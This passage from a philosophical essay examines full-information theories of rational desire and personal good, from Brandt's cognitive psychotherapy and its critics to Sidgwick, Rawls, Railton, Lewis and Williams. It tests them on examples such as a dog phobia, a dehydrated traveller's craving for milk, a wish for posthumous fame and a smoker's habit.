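The last kind comes from severe deprivation early in life. Someone who grew up poor may be driven to accumulate money long after she has enough, and someone whom everybody neglected as a child may need recognition in the same way. Piper doubts that reflecting on where such desires came from would remove them. Remembering poverty might even strengthen a person's desire for wealth, by giving her a reason to congratulate herself. This is plausible, but it concerns only one of the facts she could consider. On Brandt's learning theory, she should also dwell on how her situation has changed, since she now owns a house and another ten thousand pounds won't change what she eats. Whether that would work is an empirical question, which Piper's doubt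 and Brandt's confidence don't settle.

As an example of the full procedure, suppose a neighbour's collie bit Ruth when she was four. She has disliked dogs ever since, and she plans to specialise in cattle.

She first has to check that the aversion is intrinsic. She sets aside every thought about what dogs might do to her, and finds that she would still rather not be in a room with one, even if it is asleep. On Brandt's theory, she acquired the aversion when she felt the pain of the bite and saw the collie at the same time. It then spread to other dogs by generalisation, so she minds sheepdogs very much and pugs hardly at all.

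Next she collects the facts. The collie had a broken leg, and she had just fallen on it. The village vet has handled several thousand dogs, and nine have bitten him. The old labrador next door has never bitten anybody and likes to rest its chin on visitors' knees. None of this surprises Ruth. She has known most of it for years, and it has not changed how she feels.

She hasn't yet gone over it in the right way. To do so, every day for some weeks, when she is wide awake and a dog comes to mind, she pictures the collie and its leg, then the labrador, and practises discrimination by dwelling on how they differ. She pictures the labrador coming into the room and nothing bad happening, which should produce inhibition. She also pictures its chin on her knee, so that something mildly pleasant replaces the bite, as in counter-conditioning.

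In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a vet may tell a woman who dislikes dogs how many have bitten him, but he may not call her dislike silly, because she admires him and the remark would be a value judgment. Her mother can't pay her to continue the procedure, and breathing exercises aren't allowed either. A clinician would probably have her sit with an actual labrador, but Brandt's procedure relies on reflection alone.

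If Ruth no longer minds dogs at the end of all this, her aversion was irrational. If she now minds only collies, it was irrational to that extent. And if she can see the labrador clearly in her mind, believes everything she has learned about it and still wants to leave the room, then by Brandt's definition her aversion is rational. (She needn't actually spend the weeks on it. The aversion is already rational or irrational, depending on what would happen if she did.)

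### Desires learned too early to lose

Brandt saw that people may learn some desires so firmly at an early age that neither inhibition nor anything else will extinguish them, and that these desires would pass the test for that reason alone. He writes, "By my definition these qualify as rational", and grants that readers may find this surprising.

Sennett thinks it is much worse than surprising. He describes a man who eats compulsively despite being fully aware of the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even after losing his job, family and friends. If the facts don't extinguish their desires, both desires are rational by Brandt's definition, though they look like paradigms of irrationality. Sennett also considers people so withdrawn that no fact affects what they want, which means all their desires would pass Brandt's test. Brandt could reply that he was writing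 about people who function normally, but Sennett thinks many normal people have a desire or two of the same sort.

Sennett dismisses the reply that the eater and the drinker haven't fully appreciated the facts as speculation, or as question-begging if the only evidence for it is that they still have the cravings. This is a little quick, because Brandt's procedure demands much more than awareness of a danger. Few drinkers have tried anything like it, so it is also speculation that their cravings would survive it. But Brandt admits that some desires would survive, and the objection requires only that one of them be a craving of this kind. Noah Lemos, whom Sennett quotes, similarly says it isn't clear that cognitive psychotherapy would remove every intense craving. Even if it did remove some, Lemos doesn't see why freedom from them should be part of what it means to act rationally.

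A better defence of Brandt is that calling a desire rational means only that facts and logic can't dislodge it, so acting on it may still be unwise. The eater also wants to live, and with all the facts before him he might leave the cake alone. In that case it isn't rational for him to eat it, even if his craving is rational. This defence works for some people, but not for the alcoholic who would go on drinking with all the facts vividly in mind. Drinking is what he would do with the best possible awareness of the facts and with desires that had all passed the test, so it counts as *fully* rational.

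Sennett suggests recognising a third class of desires. Desires that cognitive psychotherapy would change would be irrational, those it would create or strengthen would be rational, and those it would not affect would be non-rational. If nothing affects the drinker's craving, it would be neither rational nor irrational. Sennett complains that Brandt rules out this third class by definition and never argues against it.

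The third class, non-rational desires, is attractive, and Hume would probably have welcomed it, but it would create a problem for Brandt. Most people want to avoid pain, and vivid facts about pain may leave that desire unchanged. The desire would then be non-rational, and if "good" means "rationally desired", Brandt couldn't say that it is good to avoid pain. He could redefine "good" as "desired and not irrationally", but then what the drinker craves would again count as good, along with the objects of all other non-rational desires.

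Piper traces the difficulty to a choice Brandt made. She compares his test with John Stuart Mill's view that one pleasure is higher than another if most people who know both prefer it. On what she calls the democratic reading, their preference *makes* the pleasure higher. On the elite reading, they prefer it because their experience lets them recognise that it is higher. Brandt's test could work either way, and he chose the democratic version, on which a desire is rational because it survives, for whatever reason. On the elite version, a desire would survive because the person saw that it was rational. That would deal with the alcoholic, but it would require a standard of rational desire independent of the test, and Brandt was trying to do without one.

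### Relevance and repetition

Piper also argues that the test is circular. On Brandt's account, information is relevant if it would affect the desire, and the test exposes the desire to relevant information. Suppose someone wants to drink himself into oblivion, and nothing he has read in medical journals about his liver affects this desire. The state of his liver is then irrelevant to whether his desire is rational. Nobody can accuse him of ignoring relevant facts, because any fact that doesn't affect his desire is by definition irrelevant.

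"Circular" may be the wrong word. Brandt could avoid the circle by deleting "relevant" from his definition and saying that a desire is irrational if some available information would extinguish it when vividly and repeatedly represented. The result would be almost the same. He could add that the drinker has only read about his liver, and hasn't pictured it every day for a month. But he would be conceding the more important part of Piper's objection, that the relevance requirement doesn't exclude any information because of its content. A fact about the drinker's liver would count for more than a fact about the moons of Jupiter only if it had more effect on him.

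The opposite problem also arises. The history of veterinary licensing that bored Ruth into giving up her ambition contained nothing new about treating animals. But by Brandt's test, if going over it vividly would extinguish her desire, it is relevant and her desire is irrational. Velleman's phrase "specific effect" might help if four hundred equally dry pages on any subject would have dulled her enthusiasm for whatever she was considering. It wouldn't help with the diner who can't eat tripe once he has pictured where it comes from, because the effect on him is specific and it still isn't obvious that he has made a mistake.

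The repetition requirement raises a different worry, which Brandt himself recognized. If people acquire nearly all their desires by association, then nearly all those desires depend on a link that a person could learn to recognize as mere association. A woman's affection for her mother may have begun with food and warmth. If she reminded herself every morning that her mother and a warm meal are different things, the affection might in theory narrow or fade. In a passage that Piper quotes, Brandt mentions this case along with a liking for Christmas carols and even the desire for one's own happiness, and he agrees that a test condemning all of these would be too broad.

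Brandt answers that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". It isn't enough that we can conceive of the desire fading. Piper replies that this is no distinction, because any situation in which something *would* happen is also one we merely conceive. This seems wrong. We can conceive of a wine glass bouncing off a stone floor, but it would break, and we know this about glasses we have never dropped.

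Piper adds that if Brandt had spoken of what *will* diminish a desire, he couldn't have said in advance which desires are rational, as he wants to do for benevolent desires in particular. With "would" he can make predictions, but they are only as reliable as the psychology behind them. His answer also doesn't guarantee that the desires in the examples of mothers and carols are rational. If enough mornings of reflection really would wear out the woman's affection, he has to call it irrational.

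Sennett's remark about repetition applies here too. Someone who hears a fact, understands it and doesn't doubt it doesn't ordinarily need to hear it again to believe it properly. Repetition may be needed for the fact to sink in, and up to a point that sounds like taking it in more fully. But by the five-hundredth morning, the woman isn't learning anything about her mother. If her affection goes then, it's more likely because she has worn it out.

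### Why facts and not drugs

Drugs, psychoanalysis, and systematic reward and punishment also change what people want, which Sennett calls overdetermination. Because facts can change desires, Brandt infers that desires can be rational or irrational. But a behaviourist could just as justifiably infer that desires are conditioned responses, and someone who prescribes drugs could infer that they are brain states that facts only happen to affect.

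Brandt could reply that he never said facts were the only influence on desire, or the strongest. He singles them out because people want to know which of their desires would survive learning the facts, and they can't find that out from how a desire responds to a pill. Sennett anticipates something like this by comparing desires with beliefs. Drugs can change beliefs too, and we don't conclude that beliefs have nothing to do with evidence. But there is an argument for treating evidence differently from drugs when it comes to belief, since evidence changes beliefs through the normal process of forming them, while drugs disrupt that process. Sennett finds no such argument for desire. For all Brandt shows, cognitive psychotherapy may itself disrupt the way people normally come to want things.

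Brandt's learning theory makes this harder to answer. On the theory, Ruth's thoughts about the labrador weaken her aversion by inhibition and counter-conditioning, the same processes by which a laboratory animal stops avoiding a lever. A vivid falsehood about the labrador should work equally well if she believed it. Brandt requires the information to be true, but its truth plays no part in how the desire changes. In a closely related objection, Piper argues that Brandt has confused conditioning with deliberation, and that he has at best found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

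The procedure can still be useful. A person whose dislike of dogs comes from an encounter with one injured collie may well be better off without that dislike, and it is safer to lose it through true thoughts than false ones.

Norman Daniels, whose criticisms Sennett reports, thinks cognitive psychotherapy is too weak because some clearly mistaken desires would survive it. He suggests using more powerful techniques on those. Brandt could hardly agree, because he would need a standard other than the test to pick out these desires in advance, and he would have to let rewards, drugs or experts back in. Daniels's deeper worry is that classical learning theory may be only a fragment of an adequate theory of learning. He notes that Brandt made little effort to connect it with recent work in cognitive psychology, especially on child development.

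Brandt had prepared two replies to such doubts. First, he would state his psychological generalisations openly, with evidence where he could, and he was prepared to defend them. Second, even if they needed revision, he would have shown how to use a psychological theory to support normative principles, so others could do the same with a better theory. The second reply protects his definitions, which mention only what would happen to a desire and not why, but it doesn't protect his list of four kinds of mistaken desire. If picturing facts about poverty does nothing to a drive for wealth that began in childhood, that drive is rational by his own definition, and he was wrong to put it on the list.

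## Other full-information accounts, from Sidgwick to Railton and Lewis

Under Brandt's test, a drinker's craving is rational if going over the facts doesn't weaken it. Other philosophers ask how an informed person would expect to feel about getting what she wants, what plan she would choose for her whole life, or what she would advise her present, less informed self to do. On some of these accounts, a persistent craving matters less, because someone can go on wanting a drink and still advise herself not to have one.

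### A forecast and a plan

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick understood a person's good in terms of what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of the state of attainment or fruition" (quoted in Heathwood), rather than what she actually desires. With an intellectual forecast of life as a vet, Ruth would know how many vaccinations she was going to give, and with an emotional one she would also feel in advance what giving the fortieth of the week is like.

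This forecast covers only the thing she wants, and getting it might have bad consequences. So Sidgwick gave a second formula, which defines a person's future good on the whole as what she would now desire and seek on the whole if she now accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to her. What she will actually want later, say at seventy, counts only as one of the things she foresees.

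Neither formula contains a judgement of value, since both concern only what somebody would want. Sidgwick thought this was a defect, because he held that to call something good is partly to say that reason recommends it. He preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she had only herself to consider.

Heathwood traces the account in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) back to Sidgwick. Rawls holds that the most rational long-term plan of life for a person determines her good. She would find this plan by reflecting carefully, in the light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out the various plans, and picking the one that would best realise her more fundamental desires. Rawls calls this way of choosing "full deliberative rationality". The plan also has to satisfy some principles of rational choice.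 For example, she shouldn't adopt a plan if another would achieve all the same aims and further ones.

Rawls's formula assesses whole plans, so a single desire matters through its place in a plan. Ruth's desire for the village football team to win could survive any amount of information, and the best plan for her might still set aside no Saturdays for it. Her more fundamental desires differ because she uses them to judge the plans. The review may change them, but Rawls, unlike Brandt, doesn't require her to test each one.

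Rawls also allows that deliberation takes time, and that it is rational to stop when more of it would probably not be worth the trouble. A person can therefore choose sensibly and, through no fault of her own, miss her good because her plan isn't the best one for her.

### The informed self as adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives an account of non-moral good, meaning what is good *for* somebody rather than morally good. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, knows the relevant laws of nature, and makes no mistakes about means and ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer identifies A's objective interests,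 and something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of them.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with his homesickness, and he knows how unappetising Lonnie would find them. So he might well want himself to want clear fluids, not milk, if he were in Lonnie's place. A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad would recover whether he understood his condition or was just lucky in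 what he wanted.

Lonnie's case doesn't show why A+ has to be an adviser, because a fully informed Lonnie with the same upset stomach would presumably want water for himself too. Railton explains in a footnote that full information changes a person, so A+ may want quite different things than A does. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, because he has it all and knows that he does. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, learning more would not be good for A, even if he badly needed to. But A+ could still want to want more knowledge if he were in A's position.

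Tastes raise the same difficulty. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says that nobody would do him a favour by giving him caviar now, though he might love it after training his palate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like a hard problem to work on, but it hardly follows that the labourer would benefit from being given one. If the informed self is giving advice, however, he can take into account that the labourer knows no mathematics.

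The step to advice helps, but it doesn't entirely keep out the informed self's own desires. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set them aside when he thinks about A. He compares this to a measuring instrument disturbing the thing it measures. He also needs A+ to have reasonably definite wants. We can often say how a person's desires would change if she learned one more thing, and he suggests building up to A+ by many such small changes. He admits that this works only if the order in which A+ learns the facts makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

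Advice can also be hostile. Heathwood imagines an ideal adviser who finds the actual person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and thinks that, if he were ever that uncultivated himself, somebody should shoot him. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the person he advises, and the account was supposed to explain what that is.

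Shemmer raises a related objection using the example of two neighbours. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects John's goals and not the neighbour's good. Shemmer asks why an informed self's wants for the actual self should be any different. An informed self who likes expensive wine could subtract from those wants whatever the actual self wouldn't enjoy enough to justify the price. But he would need a standard for adjusting his desires to someone else's situation, and Shemmer argues that the adviser model doesn't supply one.

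The comparison with John is a little unfair. Railton asks A+ what he would want if he were to be in A's position, so A+ is thinking about a life he might have to live, whereas John isn't going to become his neighbour. Ordinary self-concern could therefore make A+ care about A's good, as benevolence makes people care about the good of strangers. But it won't always, since Heathwood's adviser is also thinking about himself when he says he would rather be shot.

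On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the effects of various drinks. The adviser's wanting something doesn't *make* it good for A. Similarly, if a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, a perfectly informed physicist will expect that rate with a confidence of one in five, and the chance explains the confidence. On this analogy, Lonnie-Plus detects what is good for Lonnie rather than deciding it. The account is still close to subjectivism, because the facts that make something good for Lonnie are the ones Lonnie-Plus would use to work out what to want for him.

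### Lewis on value and Williams on reasons

A person can ask whether something is worth valuing without asking whether it would benefit her. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which things belong to the category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition holds necessarily.

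*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) sets out part of Lewis's account of value. On this account, to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. This means picturing as thoroughly as possible what it would be like for it to come about.

Valuing is therefore a second-order attitude, a desire about one's own desires. If a smoker craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't, he desires them without valuing them. Someone who has lost her enthusiasm for music and wants it back may value music while having little desire to hear any.

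Who "we" are depends on how many people share the disposition. Nolan explains that in the limiting case someone who talks about what is valuable may speak only for himself. At the same symposium, Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, hoped to analyse moral rightness by a desire that all rational creatures would have if they reasoned well. Lewis's formula doesn't guarantee such agreement. Lewis also worries about how far values depend on our psychology. His theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he says it "comes too close for comfort".

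Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the conclusion to do it by a sound deliberative route from the motives she already has. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, credits him with the term "internal reason" for reasons of this kind.

In Williams's best-known case, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, though he thinks he does, and his false belief would explain why he drank. Sound deliberation can't rely on a falsehood. Without the false belief, the man would want a gin just as much, but he couldn't reason from that desire to drinking from this bottle. Hume would say much the same, since the man has only chosen the wrong means.

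Williams counts more as deliberation than Hume does. He includes working out how to fit several aims into the time available, and finding something specific that would satisfy a vague want, such as the wish for an entertaining evening. He also includes imagination, since someone who pictures an outcome more concretely may lose her desire for it or acquire a new one. Williams thinks there is no sharp limit to what deliberation could produce, so it may be unclear whether a person has a given reason. But she always starts from her own motives, and doesn't first have to become a being with unlimited powers of thought.

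Reasons of this kind can depend on facts the person doesn't know. Lonnie wants to feel better, and if he knew the relevant facts, he could reason soundly from that desire to drinking a jug of water. Williams can therefore say Lonnie has a reason to drink it, although he has never thought of doing so.

### Surviving the facts and choosing in the light of them

| Account | Facts supplied | What else is corrected | Whose desire gives the verdict | What the verdict is about |
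|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Available facts that would affect the desire, vividly and repeatedly | Errors of logic | The person's own, after the procedure | Whether a desire is rational, and so what is "good" |
| Sidgwick | What getting the thing would be like, and the consequences of every open course | Failures of imagination | The person's own, now, with the forecast | Her good |
| Rawls | All relevant facts about carrying out each plan | Breaches of the principles of rational choice | The person's own more fundamental desires, through her choice of plan | Her good |
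| Railton | Everything about the person and her circumstances, with the laws of nature | Limits of thought and imagination, and errors about means | Her informed self's, on behalf of her actual self | Her non-moral good |
| Lewis | What it would be like for the thing to come about | Nothing further | Ours, about what to desire | Value |
| Williams | Truths that replace the false beliefs behind a decision | Unsound deliberation, including lack of imagination | The person's own existing motives | Reasons for action |

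Brandt requires that a desire either survive exposure to the facts or be produced by it. Sidgwick's formula treats a person's existing desires the same way, because what she wants is good for her only if she would still want it after seeing the forecast. Williams demands less. He holds that a desire that depends on a false belief gives her no reason to act, and that she might lose other desires by deliberating, but he doesn't test every desire separately.

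The adviser model doesn't require this. Railton says that if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want his desire for milk to be effective. He doesn't say that the craving would go. More generally, he accepts that someone may still have a desire after becoming convinced that full reflection doesn't support it, though she would presumably count this against acting on it. So even if Lonnie knew everything about dehydration and still longed for milk, milk wouldn't be good for him. On Lewis's account too, the craving may stay or go, and the verdict depends on whether Lonnie would want to have it.

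This is an advantage in Sennett's case of the alcoholic, whose informed self may have the same craving and still want him not to drink. But facts may have as little effect on a desire about one's desires as on a craving for drink. Suppose strict parents taught a woman to be ashamed of resting, so firmly that no facts about health or happiness could change how she feels. She enjoys an idle afternoon and wishes she didn't. Her informed self might share the wish and advise her to want more work.

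### A wish to be famous after death

Edgar, a retired railway clerk, is writing a long poem. He wants people to admire it after he is dead, and he wants this for its own sake. Suppose he learns the relevant facts and dwells on them. He won't be alive to notice any readers. If he finishes the last four books, a few thousand people will know the poem well in two hundred years. Finishing will take the rest of his life, and he would have enjoyed spending those years with his sister. Suppose also that none of this reduces his wish for fame. Brandt would then call the wish rational and count posthumous fame as good.

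On Railton's account, we ask what Edgar-Plus would want Edgar to seek. Edgar-Plus may feel the pull of fame as strongly as Edgar does. But he also sees how Edgar's life would go, and he might want himself, in Edgar's place, to put the poem aside and visit his sister. In that case, seeking fame isn't good for Edgar on balance. Railton and Brandt really disagree here, since both are trying to say what is good and both have the same facts.

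Even if Edgar-Plus favored the poem, it would still be doubtful whether fame was good *for Edgar*. L. W. Sumner, whom Heathwood quotes, finds it hard to see how an event too distant to affect a person could improve her life. Sobel points out that someone might prefer saving ten thousand acres of rain forest to a boost in her career without thinking that saving the forest would benefit her more. Edgar-Plus could likewise recommend the poem because it records a dialect that will otherwise be lost, rather than because it would benefit Edgar. Sobel argues that a plausible preference account must exclude some informed preferences when measuring a person's good, and that nobody has convincingly explained which ones.

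The recommendation can also go wrong in another way. Perhaps wanting fame gets Edgar out of bed, and without that desire he would sink into depression. Edgar-Plus might then not care whether Edgar becomes famous, but still want him to want fame. The desire would be good for Edgar, but Railton's formula, read literally, seems to count the fame as good for him too.

In Lewis's test, which doesn't involve the sister, Edgar imagines as fully as he can a world in which strangers recite his lines two centuries from now, and then one in which nobody does. If he is glad to want the first, and would want to want it if he didn't, then he values posthumous fame in the ideal conditions, and it is a value for him and for anyone who shares his disposition. This is compatible with Edgar-Plus's advice to give up the poem, since something can be a value and still require too great a sacrifice. If he finds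 the wish vain and would gladly be rid of it, he desires fame without valuing it.

Edgar wants the fame, the want doesn't rest on a mistake, and finishing the last four books of the poem would get it for him. For Williams, he therefore has a reason to finish it if a sound route from his motives is enough for a reason, though Williams argued mainly that such a route is necessary. Neither the cost nor the embarrassment settles the question. Edgar also has a reason to visit his sister, because he is fond of her. If he had been planning to leave the manuscript to a publisher that closed down in 1987, he would have had no reason to post it there, just as the man with the bottle had no reason to drink.

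## How vividly a fact must be represented

Dora smokes twenty cigarettes a day and can describe accurately what they are doing to her. She believes that people who smoke as she does die about ten years early on average, and she doesn't think she is an exception. She still wants to smoke as much as ever. If a full-information test required only belief, her desire to smoke would already have passed. That makes the test look too easy, because most people would say that she knows the facts but hasn't taken them in.

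For this reason, full-information theorists usually require vividness as well. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy does, and so does Railton's account, which Loeb quotes as appealing to a "fully and vividly informed" standpoint. A fact is vivid to the degree that a person pictures or feels it as well as believing it. But picturing and feeling are different, and a person can also make a fact more vivid just by filling in the details.

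### Detail, imagery and feeling

At first, Dora thinks of the ten years she could lose to smoking only as a number. Then she works out what would happen in them. Her granddaughter would be at school, and her husband, who can't cook, would be on his own. Before that, she would probably spend some years unable to manage the stairs. These are further facts, or at least consequences she hadn't drawn from the facts she had. If they put her off smoking, she has learned something, so there is a good case for including such detail in a test of this kind.

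Sensory imagery is less straightforward. Dora can picture herself stopping for breath on the sixth stair, with one hand on the wall. The picture contains more than the sentence "I will be short of breath", but she has made up most of the extra, since nobody knows which stair it will be. It also affects her differently. The Academy of CBT's *Highlighting Mental Imagery in CBT*, a page about cognitive behavioural therapy, reports experiments in which imagery felt "more real" than verbal thought and had a stronger effect on emotion. The page compares imagery to an amplifier, which is apt, because an amplifier adds volume and no notes. (Perhaps the image also tells Dora what breathlessness is like. Whether she could know that without having been breathless is a separate question.)

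A thought can also be "vivid" in the sense that it frightens or saddens the person who has it. It is hard to see what information this adds. Dora and her brother could picture the same stair in the same detail, and only Dora might be frightened. Her brother knows how likely the illness is and what it would do to him, so even if fear is the way people appreciate danger, he could be missing only that the illness is worth fearing. That would be an evaluative fact, and these tests leave evaluative facts out. The test would also become trivial if a fact counted as vivid enough only once it had changed what the person wants, because then no desire could survive a vivid fact.

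Making information vivid doesn't reliably give it more force. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that it often has no effect on people's attitudes, and sometimes makes them more favourable and sometimes less. Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, in *Beyond the Obvious*, ran four studies on people whose mental imagery is habitually vivid. Vivid information rarely swayed these people more than others, and may even have swayed them less. These findings concern judgements and decisions, not twenty-year-old cravings, for which trials of pictorial warnings are a closer match. Still, they suggest that a theorist can't assume that vividness simply strengthens the effect a fact already has.

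Sennett objects that neither repetition nor vividness is information, and he argues that people can form beliefs properly without vividness. He grants that both conditions may be more innocuous than what Brandt bans, because they don't seem to depend on anyone's existing values. He also quotes Noah Lemos, who points out that Brandt wouldn't have needed to require maximum vividness if he had meant only that people shouldn't ignore the consequences of their actions.

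The charge seems right about emotional force and wrong about detail. But the comparison with belief is awkward for Brandt. Someone who has just watched a film about an air crash may think flying is more dangerous than she did before. We would call this a distortion, even if everything in the film was accurate, so Brandt has to explain why the same influence should improve her desires. The best answer is probably that she can estimate the risk of a crash without any idea of what a crash is like, but can hardly decide how much to mind one without such an idea. This justifies some imagination, but not as much as possible.

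### One fact in several forms

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raises the separate problem that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on their desires. Brandt describes the information in his procedure as a set of propositions, but nobody can think about a proposition without putting it into some form, such as a sentence, a diagram or a scene.

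Dora can tell herself that she will probably die at seventy-three instead of eighty-three, and picture her daughter clearing out the wardrobe ten years too soon. Or she can tell herself that she will probably live to seventy-three, and picture the nearly thirty summers she has left. Both thoughts are accurate. Suppose that picturing the wardrobe would end her desire to smoke and picturing the summers would leave it unchanged. Then the facts alone don't determine what she would want. Requiring more vividness doesn't help, since she can picture either scene as vividly as she likes. Brandt can't say she should picture the wardrobe because it would give her a better desire, since his procedure was supposed to tell us which desires are better.

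Experimental evidence suggests that the form of a fact can matter. In *Goodness*, Geurts describes a study in which Levin asked people to evaluate ground beef they might buy. One group read that it was 75% lean and the other that it was 25% fat. The first group rated it higher on several scales, including quality and taste. In a follow-up by Levin and Gaeth, a smaller difference remained even after people had tasted the beef. The study doesn't quite prove Velleman's point. A shopper might take "lean" as a hint that this beef compares well with other beef, in which case the two groups had slightly different information. Also, each group read only one description, whereas a fully informed shopper would have both.

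Dora can't go through every form of the fact, because there is no end to them. The order may also matter, since the summers may look different to someone who has just been thinking about the wardrobe. A more promising idea is to call a desire rational if it would survive the facts in every accurate form, and irrational if it would survive them in none. Dora's wish to see her granddaughter grow up would probably survive every form. But if her desire to smoke would survive some forms and not others, the test doesn't classify it as either rational or irrational. A theorist could accept that result, but Brandt would have to change his definitions to do so, because he counts every intrinsic desire as one or the other.

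### Digestion and bribery

In the examples so far, more vividness might do some good. Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), gives two in which it seems to do harm. Vivid thoughts of digestion would spoil a meal that someone is enjoying in company, and an honest official might become corrupt if he vividly imagined the rewards of bribery.

Brandt's view implies verdicts in both examples that hardly anyone would accept. If the diner would stop wanting to eat with his friends after repeatedly picturing what their stomachs were doing to the soup, his desire is irrational. If the official would lose his aversion to taking bribes and start wanting one, the aversion is irrational and the new desire is rational, because Brandt also counts as rational the desires that his procedure would produce. It seems more sensible to say that the diner and the official are right to think about something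 else.

Brandt requires repetition, and after a few weeks of picturing stomachs the diner might stop minding them, much as surgeons get used to seeing organs. His desire to eat in company would then pass the test after all. But Dora could get used to picturing the sixth stair in the same way. Her desire to smoke would then pass because the picture no longer affected her, and not because she had decided that she could put up with being breathless.

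### Limits on vividness

Brandt could appeal to his advice to picture all the outcomes equally vividly, as far as possible. The official may be tempted because he has pictured the boat he could buy more vividly than the other outcomes. He ought to give the same attention to the contractor, who will recover the cost of the boat by skimping on concrete for a school. This may well keep him honest, but it may not, because part of the harm is small losses to thousands of people he has never met, and these are harder to picture than a boat.

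Picturing everything equally vividly helps the diner less. If he pictures his friends' faces, the taste of the soup and the quiet evening he would otherwise spend at home in as much detail as the stomachs, he may want to stay at the table. But he will still feel sick, because an equally detailed thought about friendship doesn't stop nausea. And if "equally vivid" means equally moving, the advice is wrong, since a burnt tongue shouldn't move anybody as much as the loss of a friend.

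In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that Brandt has no criterion for when someone has represented an option adequately. She notes that Brandt himself quotes the psychologist R. N. Shepard's observation that people sometimes realise after a choice that it wasn't the best one even by their own standards. If the diner leaves early and regrets it in the taxi, the natural explanation is that he gave the stomachs too much attention and his friends too little. Brandt can't give that explanation without some idea of how much attention each deserved.

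Accuracy might supply the standard: a person needs only enough vividness to avoid being wrong about what things will be like. Dora falls short, because her first winter of real breathlessness would come as a shock to her. The diner meets the standard, because an accurate forecast of the evening would include the soup and the conversation, but not the sight of a stomach. Accuracy also sets an upper limit. If Dora imagines the stairs as worse than they will be, the image misleads her, even though it might do more to stop her smoking. Such distortion is a real possibility, since *What is Mental Imagery?* links abnormal imagery to disturbances of emotion and motivation across a range of mental disorders.

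This is the best reply for the meal, but its range is limited. An accurate forecast of the boat may be just as tempting as an exaggerated one. The reply is also of little help with desires for things the person will never experience. Edgar, for instance, won't experience people reading his poem after his death, so he can't use a forecast of his own experience to decide how vividly to picture them.

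Another proposal is to count only changes in desire that the *content* of a fact explains. Read loosely, this still counts the diner's disgust, because he feels sick from thinking about digestion, and an equally vivid thought about a gearbox wouldn't sicken him. So the content must do more than set off a reaction. One way to check whether it does is to see if a story he knows to be false would have the same effect. Suppose a child at the table tells him to imagine a live toad in his neighbour's stomach, and he puts down his spoon even though he knows there is no toad. His reaction to the real stomachs probably doesn't depend on believing in them either. If so, he lost his appetite because of the image rather than the fact.

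Some disgust does depend on belief. A diner who can't face tripe once he has pictured where it comes from might happily eat it if he learned that the cook had made it from mushrooms. That doesn't make the loss of his desire a correction, because he wanted the tripe for its taste. The official's case is similar. His belief that the bribe would buy a boat explains why he wants the bribe. But if he is averse to dishonesty for its own sake, facts about the boat don't show that taking the money would be less dishonest than he thought.

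Railton can deal with the meal case more simply, because he asks what the vividly informed self would want his actual self to want. The informed diner may be too queasy to eat, but he knows that his actual self isn't thinking about stomachs and is enjoying the meal, so he can advise his actual self to keep eating. The bribe case is harder for Railton, because an adviser who has lost his own scruples by thinking about the boat may tell the official to take the money.

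### Corrected or overpowered

Gibbs (1997) distinguishes framing, which changes what somebody prefers by presenting the choice differently, from predisposing, which leaves the presentation alone and alters the state of the person choosing. Vivid thinking can do both at once. The diner has a new description of his dinner, and he is also nauseated. The nausea would put him off soup even if a rough sea had caused it. Brandt forbids artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, so it is odd for him to allow nausea that the diner has deliberately brought on. Brandt might answer that this nausea isn't artificial because it is a response to a fact. But it would also put the diner off any other food from the kitchen, including food he had learned nothing about.

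The diner's desire, then, has been overpowered. It will probably return when his stomach settles. Even if it never did, that wouldn't show that he had corrected anything, since enough repetition could make a passing disgust permanent.

Suppose Dora pictures the stairs every evening for a month and gives up smoking. If she quit because she now sees what the ten years contain, and would start again if a doctor could prove that her lungs were safe, she has corrected her decision to smoke. If she has also lost her liking for cigarettes, so that the smell of a freshly lit one turns her stomach, the image has overpowered that liking, however accurate it was, because picturing the stairs gave her no evidence that cigarettes were less pleasant than she had thought. Paying close attention to the cigarettes themselves might have corrected the liking, since she might have noticed that she barely tastes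 fifteen of the twenty.

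## Whether one must experience a life to be informed about it

Dora can picture herself stopping on the sixth stair, but if she has never been badly short of breath, she may still not know what it would be like. Perhaps she could learn that only by being breathless. If some facts can be learned only through experience, an adviser who knew everything relevant to a person's good would need to have experienced a great deal, including mutually exclusive lives.

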